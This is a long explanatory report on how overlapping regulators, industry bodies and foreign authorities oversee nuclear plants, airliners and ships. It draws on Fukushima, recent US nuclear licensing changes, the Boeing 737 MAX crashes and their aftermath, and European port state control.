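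The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had the clearest warning. In 2008 its engineers used a government panel's earthquake forecast to estimate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. The plant's defences were designed for 5.7 metres. Managers asked a civil engineering society to study the method further and did not build protection in the meantime. TEPCO gave the regulator its estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

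That regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. It had known since 2006 that a wave reaching the plant's ground level could knock out all electricity. That year it told operators to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines, but it tolerated long delays. The agency had also learned what the NRC required of American plants after the September 2001 attacks, including ways to cool a reactor when normal systems are lost, but it did not tell Japanese operators.

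The international reviewers did little to correct any of this. An IAEA team examined the Japanese regulator in 2007 and judged it independent in practice from the ministry's energy agency, but suggested that the law make this clearer. WANO's reviews concentrated on how people ran a plant and took its design largely as given, so they did not focus on the height of the tsunami defences. Members of the Convention discussed reports that the Japanese government had written about itself. None of these reviewers made an independent estimate of how large a tsunami could be, and on that question nearly all the reviews depended on what TEPCO and its regulator had chosen to investigate and disclose.

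In July 2012 the Japanese parliament's investigation commission called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It said the industry had captured its regulators. In 1993, for example, a government safety panel decided not to require protection against a long loss of power, and asked the utilities to help write the justification. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, drew the same lesson for the United States in an interview with Nilsen for *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (2026), pointing to self-inspections in Japan that had overlooked safety problems.

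TEPCO's engineers already had a better estimate of the wave, which regulatory independence alone would not have produced. But a regulator with no stake in promoting nuclear power would have had less reason to wait while the company commissioned further studies. In September 2012, Japan replaced the agency with a Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is outside the economy ministry and can make existing plants meet new standards. WANO decided to review plants more often and to include emergency preparedness and some design issues.

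Governments were less willing to be checked by outsiders. The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, suggested in June 2011 that the agency review a random tenth of the world's reactors over three years. Several countries objected, and the action plan governments adopted that September kept the reviews voluntary. Switzerland then proposed an amendment to the Convention that would have obliged members to design new plants to prevent lasting contamination beyond the site, and to improve existing plants towards the same goal. Opponents, including the United States, argued that ratification would take years and leave some members bound by the new text and others by the old. At a conference in February 2015 the members instead adopted the Vienna Declaration, which has similar aims but isn't legally binding.

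The opponents were right about ratification, since the amendment would have applied only to countries that accepted it. But those countries' neighbours could have cited it as a legal obligation. The European Union showed that binding rules were possible on a smaller scale by writing a similar safety objective into its own law in 2014.

### Fallout and the border

A national regulator licenses reactors for its own country, but wind and rain can carry fallout from an accident to others. In 1986 the first clear alarm outside the Soviet Union came from a Swedish power plant, where workers detected radioactivity that had travelled more than a thousand kilometres from Chernobyl. Fallout also reached Britain, where some sheep farms remained under restrictions until 2012. Governments agreed in 1986 to notify each other of accidents, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety later required them to consult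 neighbours about new sites, but neither agreement gives a country the right to stop a neighbour's reactor.

This is the same problem as the river commission's, but giving neighbours a veto could also let them make decisions whose consequences fall mostly on others. Austria rejects nuclear power and has long opposed the Czech plant at Temelín, near its border. If Austria could close Temelín, Czech consumers would lose the electricity and Austrian voters would bear hardly any of the loss. A neighbour's right to see the safety evidence and commission its own review would be easier to defend than a right to close the plant.

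Operators have one advantage over governments here, because an accident abroad can cause them losses even where their own government has no legal authority over the plant. After Fukushima, Germany decided to abandon nuclear power, and German utilities lost plants that had nothing to do with TEPCO. The risk of such losses gives WANO's members a reason to care about badly run plants abroad, although they still need a government to close one.

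### New routes around the NRC

In May 2025 President Trump signed several orders that changed the balance among American overseers. One of them, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), requires the NRC to decide on each application for a new reactor within 18 months, reconsider its radiation limits and shrink its advisory committee of outside safety experts to the legal minimum. When the Energy or Defense Department has already tested a design, the order limits the NRC's review to risks that come from the new use.

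Two further orders expand those departments' own authority. The Energy Department has long regulated its research reactors. Under the Federal Register's *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025), it also authorises private test reactors outside its laboratories. The Federal Register's *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025) covers military bases and privately funded reactors on the Energy Department's sites. A developer now has these possible routes:

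| Purpose of the reactor | Who authorises it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial power | NRC |
| Testing, without commercial electricity | Energy Department |
| Power for AI data centres or national security needs on Energy Department sites | Energy Department |
| Power for a military base under the Army's programme | Army |

The order called for three reactors on the testing route to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026) reports that four did so under the Energy Department's authority. One of them, built by Valar Atomics in Utah, was the first outside the national laboratories. The tests ran at essentially zero power, so they demonstrated the physics and the speed of construction but gave little evidence of how the reactors will behave after years of producing heat. In August the Army awarded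 up to $2.2 billion to five companies for small reactors on its bases.

To meet the deadline, the Energy Department rewrote its safety directives and shared them with the companies before the public knew the new versions existed. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) found that the department had cut about 750 pages, leaving roughly a third of the original length. The new directives dropped the long-standing requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, even below the legal limit. The department says the cuts remove unnecessary rules without endangering safety. It published the directives early in 2026, around the time the first companies were clearing their safety reviews.

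The NRC's staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to government auditors' figures in Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026). Most of the people the auditors interviewed weren't worried about safety or delays. But NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell was worried and told senators that the agency had lost its most experienced people, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. In September 2026 the NRC approved construction of a small modular reactor in Tennessee after a 14-month review, four months ahead of schedule.

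Developers can choose their overseer for a test reactor, within limits. They still need an NRC licence for an ordinary commercial plant, but the order on Energy Department sites could allow some reactors to power data centres without one. An administration official said in 2025 that the NRC would have no direct role in reactors that the two departments authorise for national security, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*.

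In December 2024, the startup Last Energy joined Texas and Utah in a lawsuit seeking to exempt small reactors from NRC licensing. It then entered the Energy Department's pilot programme, and on 20 October 2026 it applied to the NRC for a commercial project in Texas, as Freedom Bunker's *The Nuclear Startup Suing The NRC Is Asking For A Permit* (2026) describes. The company says that its test reactor uses the same full-scale core as its commercial design, so the Energy Department's tests may become evidence for the NRC's decision.

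An NRC rule from October 2026 lets developers reuse such evidence, but they must identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial plant and still meet all the NRC's requirements. Nieh has promised "no rubber-stamping", but he told senators that the NRC won't repeat the department's fuel tests. Supporters of the rule, including Valar, told the NRC that the traditional process was slow and expensive, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that the departments' different safety thresholds and classified data would weaken civilian oversight.

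The supporters have a good case for test reactors. A small one contains far less radioactive material than a commercial plant, and measurements from a working reactor can reveal mistakes that a paper review would miss. Repeating a sound experiment also wastes money. Some people who worry about the new rules also criticize the old ones. Kathryn Huff, who ran the Energy Department's nuclear office under President Biden, agrees that regulators have often applied the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle too strictly.

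The objection to who approves the reactors is harder to answer. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s largely because one agency was both promoting and regulating nuclear power. The pilot programme combines the two jobs again, and the president ordered the Energy Department to approve at least three reactors before anyone knew whether three would deserve it. That resembles the position of Japan's regulator before 2011, although for much smaller reactors. The NRC is supposed to be the independent check at the commercial stage, but its independence is now in dispute. Trump dismissed the commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025. A lawyer working on the administration's nuclear policy told officials to assume that the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do", according to records ProPublica reviewed for *DOGE goes nuclear*. The White House says that the president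 can dismiss commissioners like any other appointees.

A developer that expects the NRC to accept the Energy Department's results also has a reason to start with the agency with the easier rules. The NRC could remove much of that incentive by repeating a sample of the tests, especially those that matter most to a reactor's safety case.

INPO might have filled some of the gap, but most of the new companies haven't joined. In April 2026 only one of the nine companies in the pilot programme belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another hoped to join that year, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not settled how it would oversee very small reactors. The startups' hesitation is understandable, since many have no plant to operate yet. But Nieh has defended plans for fewer NRC inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture,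 and INPO built that culture among utilities that had run reactors for decades. An internal proposal that Nilsen described in March would have cut annual inspection hours at existing plants by 40 percent but kept the resident inspectors. Insurers may eventually lead the startups to join INPO, since they consult its standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

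## Aircraft: the manufacturer, its regulator and regulators abroad

An airliner needs approval in every country where an airline wants to register it, whereas a nuclear power plant is regulated mainly by the country it stands in. A dozen or more aviation authorities may therefore approve the same Boeing design. They rely heavily on one another, and few repeat the full examination. This saves years of work, but with the 737 MAX it left several authorities depending on Boeing's incomplete description of its own software.

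### How an aircraft type gets approved

The common rules come from the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which governments signed in Chicago in 1944, and from the UN agency it created, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Its 193 member states agree on minimum standards for aircraft, crews and airports. They also promise to recognise one another's airworthiness certificates if the aircraft meet those standards. A state that departs from a standard has to notify ICAO. The organization can't license a manufacturer or ground an aircraft, so national and regional authorities do that work:

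1. **Design.** The authority of the country that designs the aircraft examines it and issues a type certificate. For Boeing this is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and for Airbus it is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).
2. **Validation.** Other authorities review the type certificate before accepting it. Bilateral agreements set out how much they take on trust, and they usually concentrate on new features and on points where their own rules differ.
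3. **Production.** The home authority approves the factory. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.
4. **Service.** If a defect appears later, the home authority orders a repair or a new procedure, and other countries normally adopt the order. Any country can also ban an aircraft from its own airspace.

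Validation is a form of mutual recognition in which a regulator abroad accepts the home regulator's certification but rechecks part of it. A manufacturer can hardly avoid it, because an airliner accepted in only one country would sell poorly. Boeing also cannot replace the FAA with a more lenient home regulator, as Countrywide did with its bank supervisor, unless it moves its design work abroad.

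### Boeing employees who approve designs for the FAA

US law lets the FAA delegate checks to qualified private individuals. At Boeing, a unit of the company's own employees reviews designs and test results and approves many of them on the FAA's behalf. This arrangement is called Organization Designation Authorization.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is the fullest outside account of how this arrangement worked on the MAX. The FAA set up the review panel after the crashes, with members from nine foreign authorities, NASA and the FAA itself. According to the report, the Boeing unit had about 1,500 people and the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. Those engineers had to supervise the unit and also examine the work the FAA had not delegated. Each Boeing aircraft programme had two of the office's technical staff, some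 of them new to the work.

The FAA at first let Boeing's unit accept about 40 percent of the MAX's certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show that it met each rule. The agency delegated more to the unit as the project went on, including safety documents about the software that later contributed to both crashes.

### Software that outgrew its description

The MAX is a modernised version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing therefore applied for an amended type certificate, so it had to reassess only what it had changed and the areas those changes affected.

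The MAX's larger engines made its nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which automatically moves the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The first version worked only in unusual high-speed turns and could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to cover that too and let the system move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees. The new version could act on a reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor, a small vane that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the reading stayed wrong, MCAS could start again after the pilots corrected the movement.

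Boeing assumed that a pilot would recognise a malfunction within one second and respond within three more. In those four seconds the stabiliser, moving at 0.27 degrees per second, would travel about 1.1 degrees, which a pilot could manage. A full 2.5-degree movement took just over nine seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind the four-second figure, and a NASA study of working airline pilots had measured much longer reactions. In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not report this to the FAA, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

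Knowledge of the more powerful version spread very unevenly:

| Group | What it knew about MCAS before the first crash |
|---|---|
| Boeing's flight-control engineers | Both versions |
| Boeing's chief technical pilot | Only the high-speed version until November 2016 |
| FAA flight-test staff | That Boeing had changed it |
| FAA certification engineers | Not that Boeing had changed it |
| FAA staff who decided on pilot training | Not that Boeing had changed it |
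| Most airline pilots | Nothing, since the manual did not describe it |

The account of the split inside the FAA comes from an inspector general's investigation that Courthouse News reported in 2020. The split inside Boeing was just as damaging. In March 2016 the chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. That November he noticed in a simulator that MCAS now worked at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators, but he did not correct the record. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot the following year, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him.

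Boeing also had a commercial reason to make MCAS look minor. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots of the older 737 to train for the MAX in a simulator.

Even a diligent FAA engineer would have struggled to understand MCAS from Boeing's paperwork. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans and some of its safety documents to cover the low-speed version. Many of the documents were revisions of older 737 paperwork, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. The FAA received information about possible failures only in summary, and too late to influence the design. The angle-of-attack sensors escaped attention even though MCAS depended on them completely. Boeing had not altered them and MCAS did not affect them, so the rules on changed products didn't require a new review.

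The panel believed that FAA specialists who understood MCAS would probably have demanded a separate technical paper on this new use of the stabiliser. That paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise the nose.

European and Canadian authorities each reviewed how Boeing developed the MAX's systems, but neither stopped MCAS. Both relied largely on documents that Boeing had written and the FAA had accepted, so this was a common-cause failure. Brazil's authority did a little better by making its own assessment of what pilots needed to learn, and it listed MCAS among the differences they should know about. That assessment didn't expose MCAS's reliance on one sensor, but it is a small sign that a second regulator can notice more when it examines a question independently.

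### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor that a mechanic had just installed. MCAS kept pushing the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, which saved the flight. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but not that the crew had used the cut-off switches.

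The next morning a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people. The two crashes killed 346 people in total.

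Some commentators blamed the airlines. The House committee acknowledged Lion Air's poor safety record and allegations about maintenance at both airlines. But both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, and nobody had taught the Lion Air crew that MCAS existed. Better airlines might have prevented one or both accidents, but that is a poor defence of the aircraft, because Boeing sold it to airlines of every standard.

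After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual to remind pilots how to handle a runaway stabiliser. That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a software fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime of roughly 45 years, or one every three years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

### Three days in March 2019

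The Ethiopian crash produced a rare case in which many overseers faced the same decision at the same time:

- **11 March:** China grounded its MAX aircraft, nearly a hundred of them, and Indonesia followed. The FAA told airlines and other authorities that the MAX was still airworthy.
- **12 March:** Singapore, Australia, Britain and then EASA, for the whole European Union, banned MAX flights. The FAA's acting head said that he saw no basis for grounding it.
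- **13 March:** Canada banned the MAX in the morning, citing new satellite tracking data. The FAA grounded it that afternoon, citing the same data and evidence from the crash site.

China and Europe had no better evidence than the FAA, but they judged that two similar crashes of a new aircraft within five months were enough reason to ground it. The FAA wanted data linking the two crashes. Britain, Australia and the EU grounded the aircraft a day after China did, which makes it hard to sustain some observers' suspicion that China, then in a trade war with the United States, had a political motive.

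The foreign authorities acted quickly because they did not need consent from the FAA or each other. But each could protect only its own airspace and airlines, so Americans would have kept flying in the MAX if the FAA had not grounded it too.

### What the inquiries blamed

The House committee's staff investigated for 18 months and collected about 600,000 pages of records. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the main themes, among them production pressure, faulty assumptions, a culture of concealment and "conflicted representation", in which Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA sometimes failed to pass on problems. The committee also accused the FAA of letting Boeing capture it.

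Staff for the committee's Democratic majority wrote this report, which may be a reason to discount its harsher language, but less partisan investigators found much the same weaknesses. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's unit lacked adequate independence. In some cases the same engineer had worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA, according to Aviación al Día's *New report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of 737 MAX* (2021).

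The auditors and the Joint Authorities Technical Review also agreed that the FAA and Boeing had broadly followed the established process, although the panel questioned whether the MAX met certain rules. The House committee concluded that a process that can approve such an aircraft is defective. This is a more serious problem than a breach of the process would have been, because punishing Boeing would not repair the process.

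FAA officials had concentrated on features that they thought riskier than MCAS, such as the engines and landing gear, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. That was a sensible way to use a small staff, but it failed because the FAA chose its priorities from a description that made MCAS look harmless.

### The reform law and Europe's own tests

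The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems and changes to them. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The agency must also approve the people inside the company who act on its behalf, and it can fine managers who pressure them. These provisions address the MCAS failure quite directly. The rule on changed products is a harder problem, and the inspector general still lists a recommendation to update it as open.

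EASA decided not to rely on the FAA's judgement of the repaired aircraft. It reviewed the design changes without delegating any of the work, looked again at other critical parts of the flight controls, and sent its own pilots to fly the MAX in September 2020. Canada also did its own test flights.

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after a grounding of 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area. The revised software compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once per event and leaves the pilots enough control to override it. EASA cleared the aircraft ten weeks later with some conditions of its own, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with it only in January 2023.

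Two later developments suggest that Europe's caution was worth the delay. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. The tests were part of the process meant to restore confidence, and a regulator that accepted the results would have relied on tainted evidence. EASA had also pressed for a further source of angle-of-attack data and a simple way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. Boeing agreed to develop the data source, and in 2022 Congress required both improvements across the whole MAX fleet. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* gives October 2029 as the deadline for existing aircraft.

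One foreign authority therefore improved the aircraft for passengers everywhere by running its own tests. This was expensive, and few countries could have afforded it. Smaller authorities have little choice but to rely on the FAA or EASA, so it matters a lot to them that these two check each other.

### Missing bolts and a limit on production

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet. The panel, a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug during a repair and put it back without the four bolts that should have held it.

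This time the FAA acted first and grounded 171 aircraft within a day. The fault was in production rather than design, so better certification of new software would not have prevented it. Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, admitted to senators that the agency had been too "hands off", doing too many paperwork audits and too few inspections.

The FAA also stopped Boeing from building more than 38 MAX aircraft a month, an unusual way for a regulator to restrict a manufacturer. Grounding a fleet hurts airlines and passengers as well as the manufacturer, and a fine may be small compared with the profit from faster production. A production limit costs the manufacturer money every month until the regulator is satisfied, while existing aircraft can keep flying.

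The agency had already taken back the task of issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019, and for the larger 787 in 2022. It returned both in stages:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA issue certificates in alternate weeks |
| October 2025 | Production limit rises from 38 to 42 a month |
| July 2026 | Boeing may issue certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft |
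| October 2026 | FAA certifies the MAX 10, the largest version |

*FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) called the July decision a significant milestone as Boeing increased production. The decision followed an eight-month safety review (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). Having FAA inspectors and Boeing employees certify aircraft in alternate weeks was a good idea because the FAA could compare the aircraft each group certified, much as researchers compared bank examiners who took turns.

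The MAX 10 is the first airliner to go through the full requirements of the 2020 law. Boeing reported nearly 1,000 test flights and more than 2,000 flight hours. Airlines had ordered 1,555 by the time the FAA approved it, a sign of the pressure on both the company and the regulator to finish. The approval nevertheless took years longer than Boeing had hoped.

### Certificates as bargaining chips

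Certification determines whether airlines and other owners can buy, register and fly an aircraft in a country, so a government could use it to put strong pressure on another country in a trade dispute. President Trump tried to do this on 29 January 2026. He said that Canada had wrongly refused to certify four business jets from the American manufacturer Gulfstream. Bloomberg's *Trump Threatens Canada With More Tariffs Over Jet Snag* (2026) reports that he threatened to withdraw US certification from new Canadian-made aircraft, and to impose a 50 percent tariff on them, until Canada certified the Gulfstream jets. The main target was Bombardier, a Canadian company whose jets compete with Gulfstream's.

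It was unclear whether Trump could decertify Canadian aircraft. The FAA decides on certification, normally on safety grounds, as Flying's *Trump Threatens to Decertify Canadian Aircraft* pointed out. The US register also included 5,425 Canadian-made aircraft, according to data in *Trump says US decertifying Bombardier Global Express until Canada certifies Gulfstream* (2026). Officials soon said that aircraft already in service could keep flying, as domain-b's *Trump threatens aircraft tariffs and Canadian plane decertification in Gulfstream dispute* reported.

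Canada's transport minister said he did not interfere in certification but had been in touch with the manufacturers, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat* (2026). Bloomberg's *Bombardier Sees Gulfstream Nod in Canada Soon After Trump Threat* (2026) reported that by 12 February Bombardier's chief executive expected Canada's regulator to approve the Gulfstream jets soon.

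In September, Trump threatened to ban Bombardier's jet sales in the United States unless the company built its aircraft there, so it was evidently still selling jets in the country. Associated Press' *Trump threatens Canadian jetmaker Bombardier despite its extensive U.S. footprint* (2026) links the threat to the collapse of trade talks in August and mentions no safety concern. Trump dropped the threat in October during a visit to Wichita, Kansas, where Bombardier employs 1,500 people, according to The Canadian Press' *‘We’re not hurting them’* (2026).

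A president has openly threatened to use certification as leverage, though he apparently did not carry out the threat. The threat could still do some damage, because validation works only if authorities believe that their counterparts decide on technical grounds. If Canada approves a jet shortly after such a threat, other countries can't easily tell whether its engineers were satisfied or its government gave in.

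### Who checks the regulators

Three programmes assess whether national aviation authorities do their job. ICAO has audited its members since 1999, scoring their laws, staffing, licensing, inspections and accident investigation. The average score has been roughly 70 percent in recent years. ICAO publishes the results and can flag an urgent safety concern, but it leaves any penalty to other governments.

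The FAA rates the aviation regulators of countries whose airlines fly to the United States or want to. If a regulator fails to meet ICAO standards, its country's airlines can't add US routes, and US airlines can't sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers. These restrictions applied to all Mexican airlines, including well-run ones, from May 2021 until September 2023.

The European Union bans airlines outright. The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* gives the figures for June 2026:

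| Reason for the ban | Airlines |
|---|---|
| Weak oversight by the authorities of 16 countries | 126 |
| Certified in Russia | 22 |
| Safety problems at the individual airline | 6 |
| Total | 154 |

The EU added Russian airlines to its list of banned airlines in 2022 because their regulator let them fly foreign-owned aircraft without valid airworthiness certificates. All but six of the 154 airlines on the list are there mainly because their regulator is failing. A ban gives a government a strong reason to improve its oversight, but improvement can be slow. The EU removed Kyrgyzstan's airlines in June 2026, after about 20 years.

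Passengers seem to approve of the list. WAM's *European Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) describes a survey in which 75 percent of Europeans trusted the EU to update it without political or economic influence. The survey measured the list's reputation rather than its accuracy, and only 12 percent consulted the list before flying.

These programmes are good at finding authorities with too few inspectors or no proper laws, but they didn't help with the MAX. The EU had banned Lion Air from 2007 to 2016, yet the decisive failure in 2018 was by the FAA, one of the most respected authorities in the world. An auditor who checks whether a regulator has suitable procedures won't discover that its engineers have misunderstood a piece of software. Another authority's engineers have to work on the same aircraft to find that out.

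### Could the FAA do everything itself?

After the crashes, many people wanted to end delegation. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators in March 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. The FAA had an interest in making an end to delegation look expensive, but the true figure would certainly be large. Expertise is also hard to hire, because the people who best understand a new flight-control system are usually the ones building it, and a government engineer who never works on a new aircraft will gradually fall behind.

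The Joint Authorities Technical Review defended delegation on similar grounds. Most aviation authorities delegate, and the panel did not think the extent of delegation by itself compromised safety, as long as the regulator stayed properly involved. It could also cite the safety record of American airlines, which had one passenger death in an accident in more than ten years.

The defenders can also cite the door plug to argue that changing who signs the certificate achieves little if nobody looks in the right place. The FAA was issuing every MAX airworthiness certificate itself in 2023, when the Alaska Airlines aircraft left the factory, and it still did not discover that four bolts were missing behind a cabin wall.

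But the defence assumes that the regulator knows what it is delegating. On the MAX, the FAA delegated responsibility for documents about MCAS to Boeing without understanding how MCAS had changed, and its 24 engineers had little chance of finding out on their own. Boeing's employees might have told the FAA, but some of them were under pressure from the company. An employee with doubts about a design first had to try to settle them within Boeing's unit. The employee could call FAA specialists directly only about narrow technical questions, and then had to send the unit a summary of the conversation.

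Delegation is therefore much easier to defend for familiar work, such as checking that a seat or a wing panel meets a rule engineers have applied for decades, than for a new system that can take control from the pilot. The FAA could check all of these new systems itself with far fewer than 10,000 extra people, but it would need enough experienced engineers to recognise one when a manufacturer describes it as a minor change.

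## Ships: flag states, private surveyors and port inspectors

A shipowner can switch to a more lenient home regulator far more easily than Boeing can, by registering the ship in another country, which takes some paperwork and a fee. From 1982, European ports made this a much less effective way to escape strict rules by coordinating their inspections of foreign ships. But ports can only inspect ships that enter them, and hundreds of tankers that carry oil for countries under sanctions now avoid the strictest ports.

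### Five overseers for one ship

Governments negotiate the rules on ships' construction, equipment, crews and pollution at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency in London. The flag state, the country where the owner registers the ship, is mainly responsible for enforcing these rules. Most flag states delegate the technical work to classification societies, private organisations that survey ships during construction and periodically afterwards.

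| Overseer | Main task | What it can do to a bad ship | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO | Writes rules | Nothing directly | Member states |
| Flag state | Registers the ship and enforces the rules | Withdraw its certificates or registration | Owner |
| Classification society | Surveys the hull and machinery | Withdraw its approval, called "class" | Owner |
| Insurer | Covers damage to others | Cancel the cover | Owner |
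| Port state | Inspects visiting foreign ships | Detain or ban it | Mostly the government |

These overseers depend on one another's documents. Insurers normally insist that a ship has class, and port inspectors begin by asking for its certificates. An owner who loses one document will soon have trouble with the others, so a private surveyor can keep a ship out of ordinary trade without a government order. But the flag state, the insurer and the company hiring the ship may all rely on the same surveyor's visit, so a corroded frame missed on that visit can mislead all three.

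### Choosing a flag

Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each country set its own conditions for registering ships. It also calls for a "genuine link" between the ship and the flag state but doesn't define the term. Many countries run open registries, which accept foreign owners and which critics call flags of convenience. Owners favour them for their lighter regulation and lower costs, according to *Flags of inconvenience* (2025), a report by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air. *Flags of Convenience*, by the NGO Shipbreaking Platform, says many of these registries lack the resources or the will to enforce international rules.

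A registry that loses a ship loses the fees that ship paid, much as American bank supervisors lost income when a large bank changed its charter. The registry's government may also have little to fear from an accident, because any spilled oil will probably wash up in another country.

Some evidence suggests that owners use this freedom to avoid inspection. Cariou and Wolff (2010), in *Do Port State Control inspections influence flag- and class-hopping phenomena in shipping?*, followed 7,500 ships over six years. Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change their flag and classification society, and so were ships that had changed them before. This doesn't establish the owners' motives, since an old ship often changes flag when somebody buys it.

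*Revisiting the Thames Formula* (2009) describes three competing remedies. Governments could define the genuine link properly, help poorer flag states pay for enforcement, or give more authority to other countries, including those whose ports the ships use. European governments made the most progress on the third.

### How the ports joined forces

In March 1978 the Amoco Cadiz, a Liberian-registered tanker owned by an American oil company, lost its steering and ran aground off Brittany, spilling more than 220,000 tonnes of crude oil. Eight North Sea states had agreed in The Hague that year to check foreign ships, and the spill created pressure for a broader arrangement. In 1982, fourteen European countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, or Paris MoU. It now has 27 active members, including Canada. Russia has been suspended since 2022.

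One strict port acting alone might mainly have driven ships to neighbouring ports. When all the ports in a region inspect, an owner with cargo for northern Europe can change the ship's flag but must still use a port that inspects. Inspectors also apply the main treaties to ships whose flag states never joined them. They record the results in a shared database under the ship's IMO number, which stays the same when the ship's name, owner or flag changes.

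A ship passes through up to four stages:

1. **Selection.** Since 2011, the members have chosen ships by their type, age, flag, classification society, operating company and record over the past 36 months. High-risk ships face an inspection about every six months and low-risk ones every two or three years.
2. **Inspection.** An officer checks the certificates and walks through the ship, then looks more closely if something seems wrong.
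3. **Detention.** The owner must correct any defects. If they make the ship unseaworthy, as EMSA's *The EU Maritime Profile* explains, inspectors can formally forbid it to leave port.
4. **Ban.** Members refuse entry to a ship after repeated detentions, or if it leaves for repairs and never arrives at the agreed yard. A first ban usually lasts three months, and later ones last longer.

Inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They found defects in 60 percent of inspections and detained the ship in 688, or 4.18 percent. They also issued 19 bans, up from 15 the year before. Inspectors pick the riskier ships, so these rates don't describe shipping in general.

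The Paris MoU also ranks flags on a white, grey or black list. It treats 7 percent as the acceptable detention rate and allows for luck. A flag with N inspections over three years goes on the black list if its detentions exceed

0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645√(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

For Cameroon, with 138 inspections, the limit is 15. Its ships had 44 detentions.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
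|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Sierra Leone | 172 | 10 | 5.8% | Grey |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

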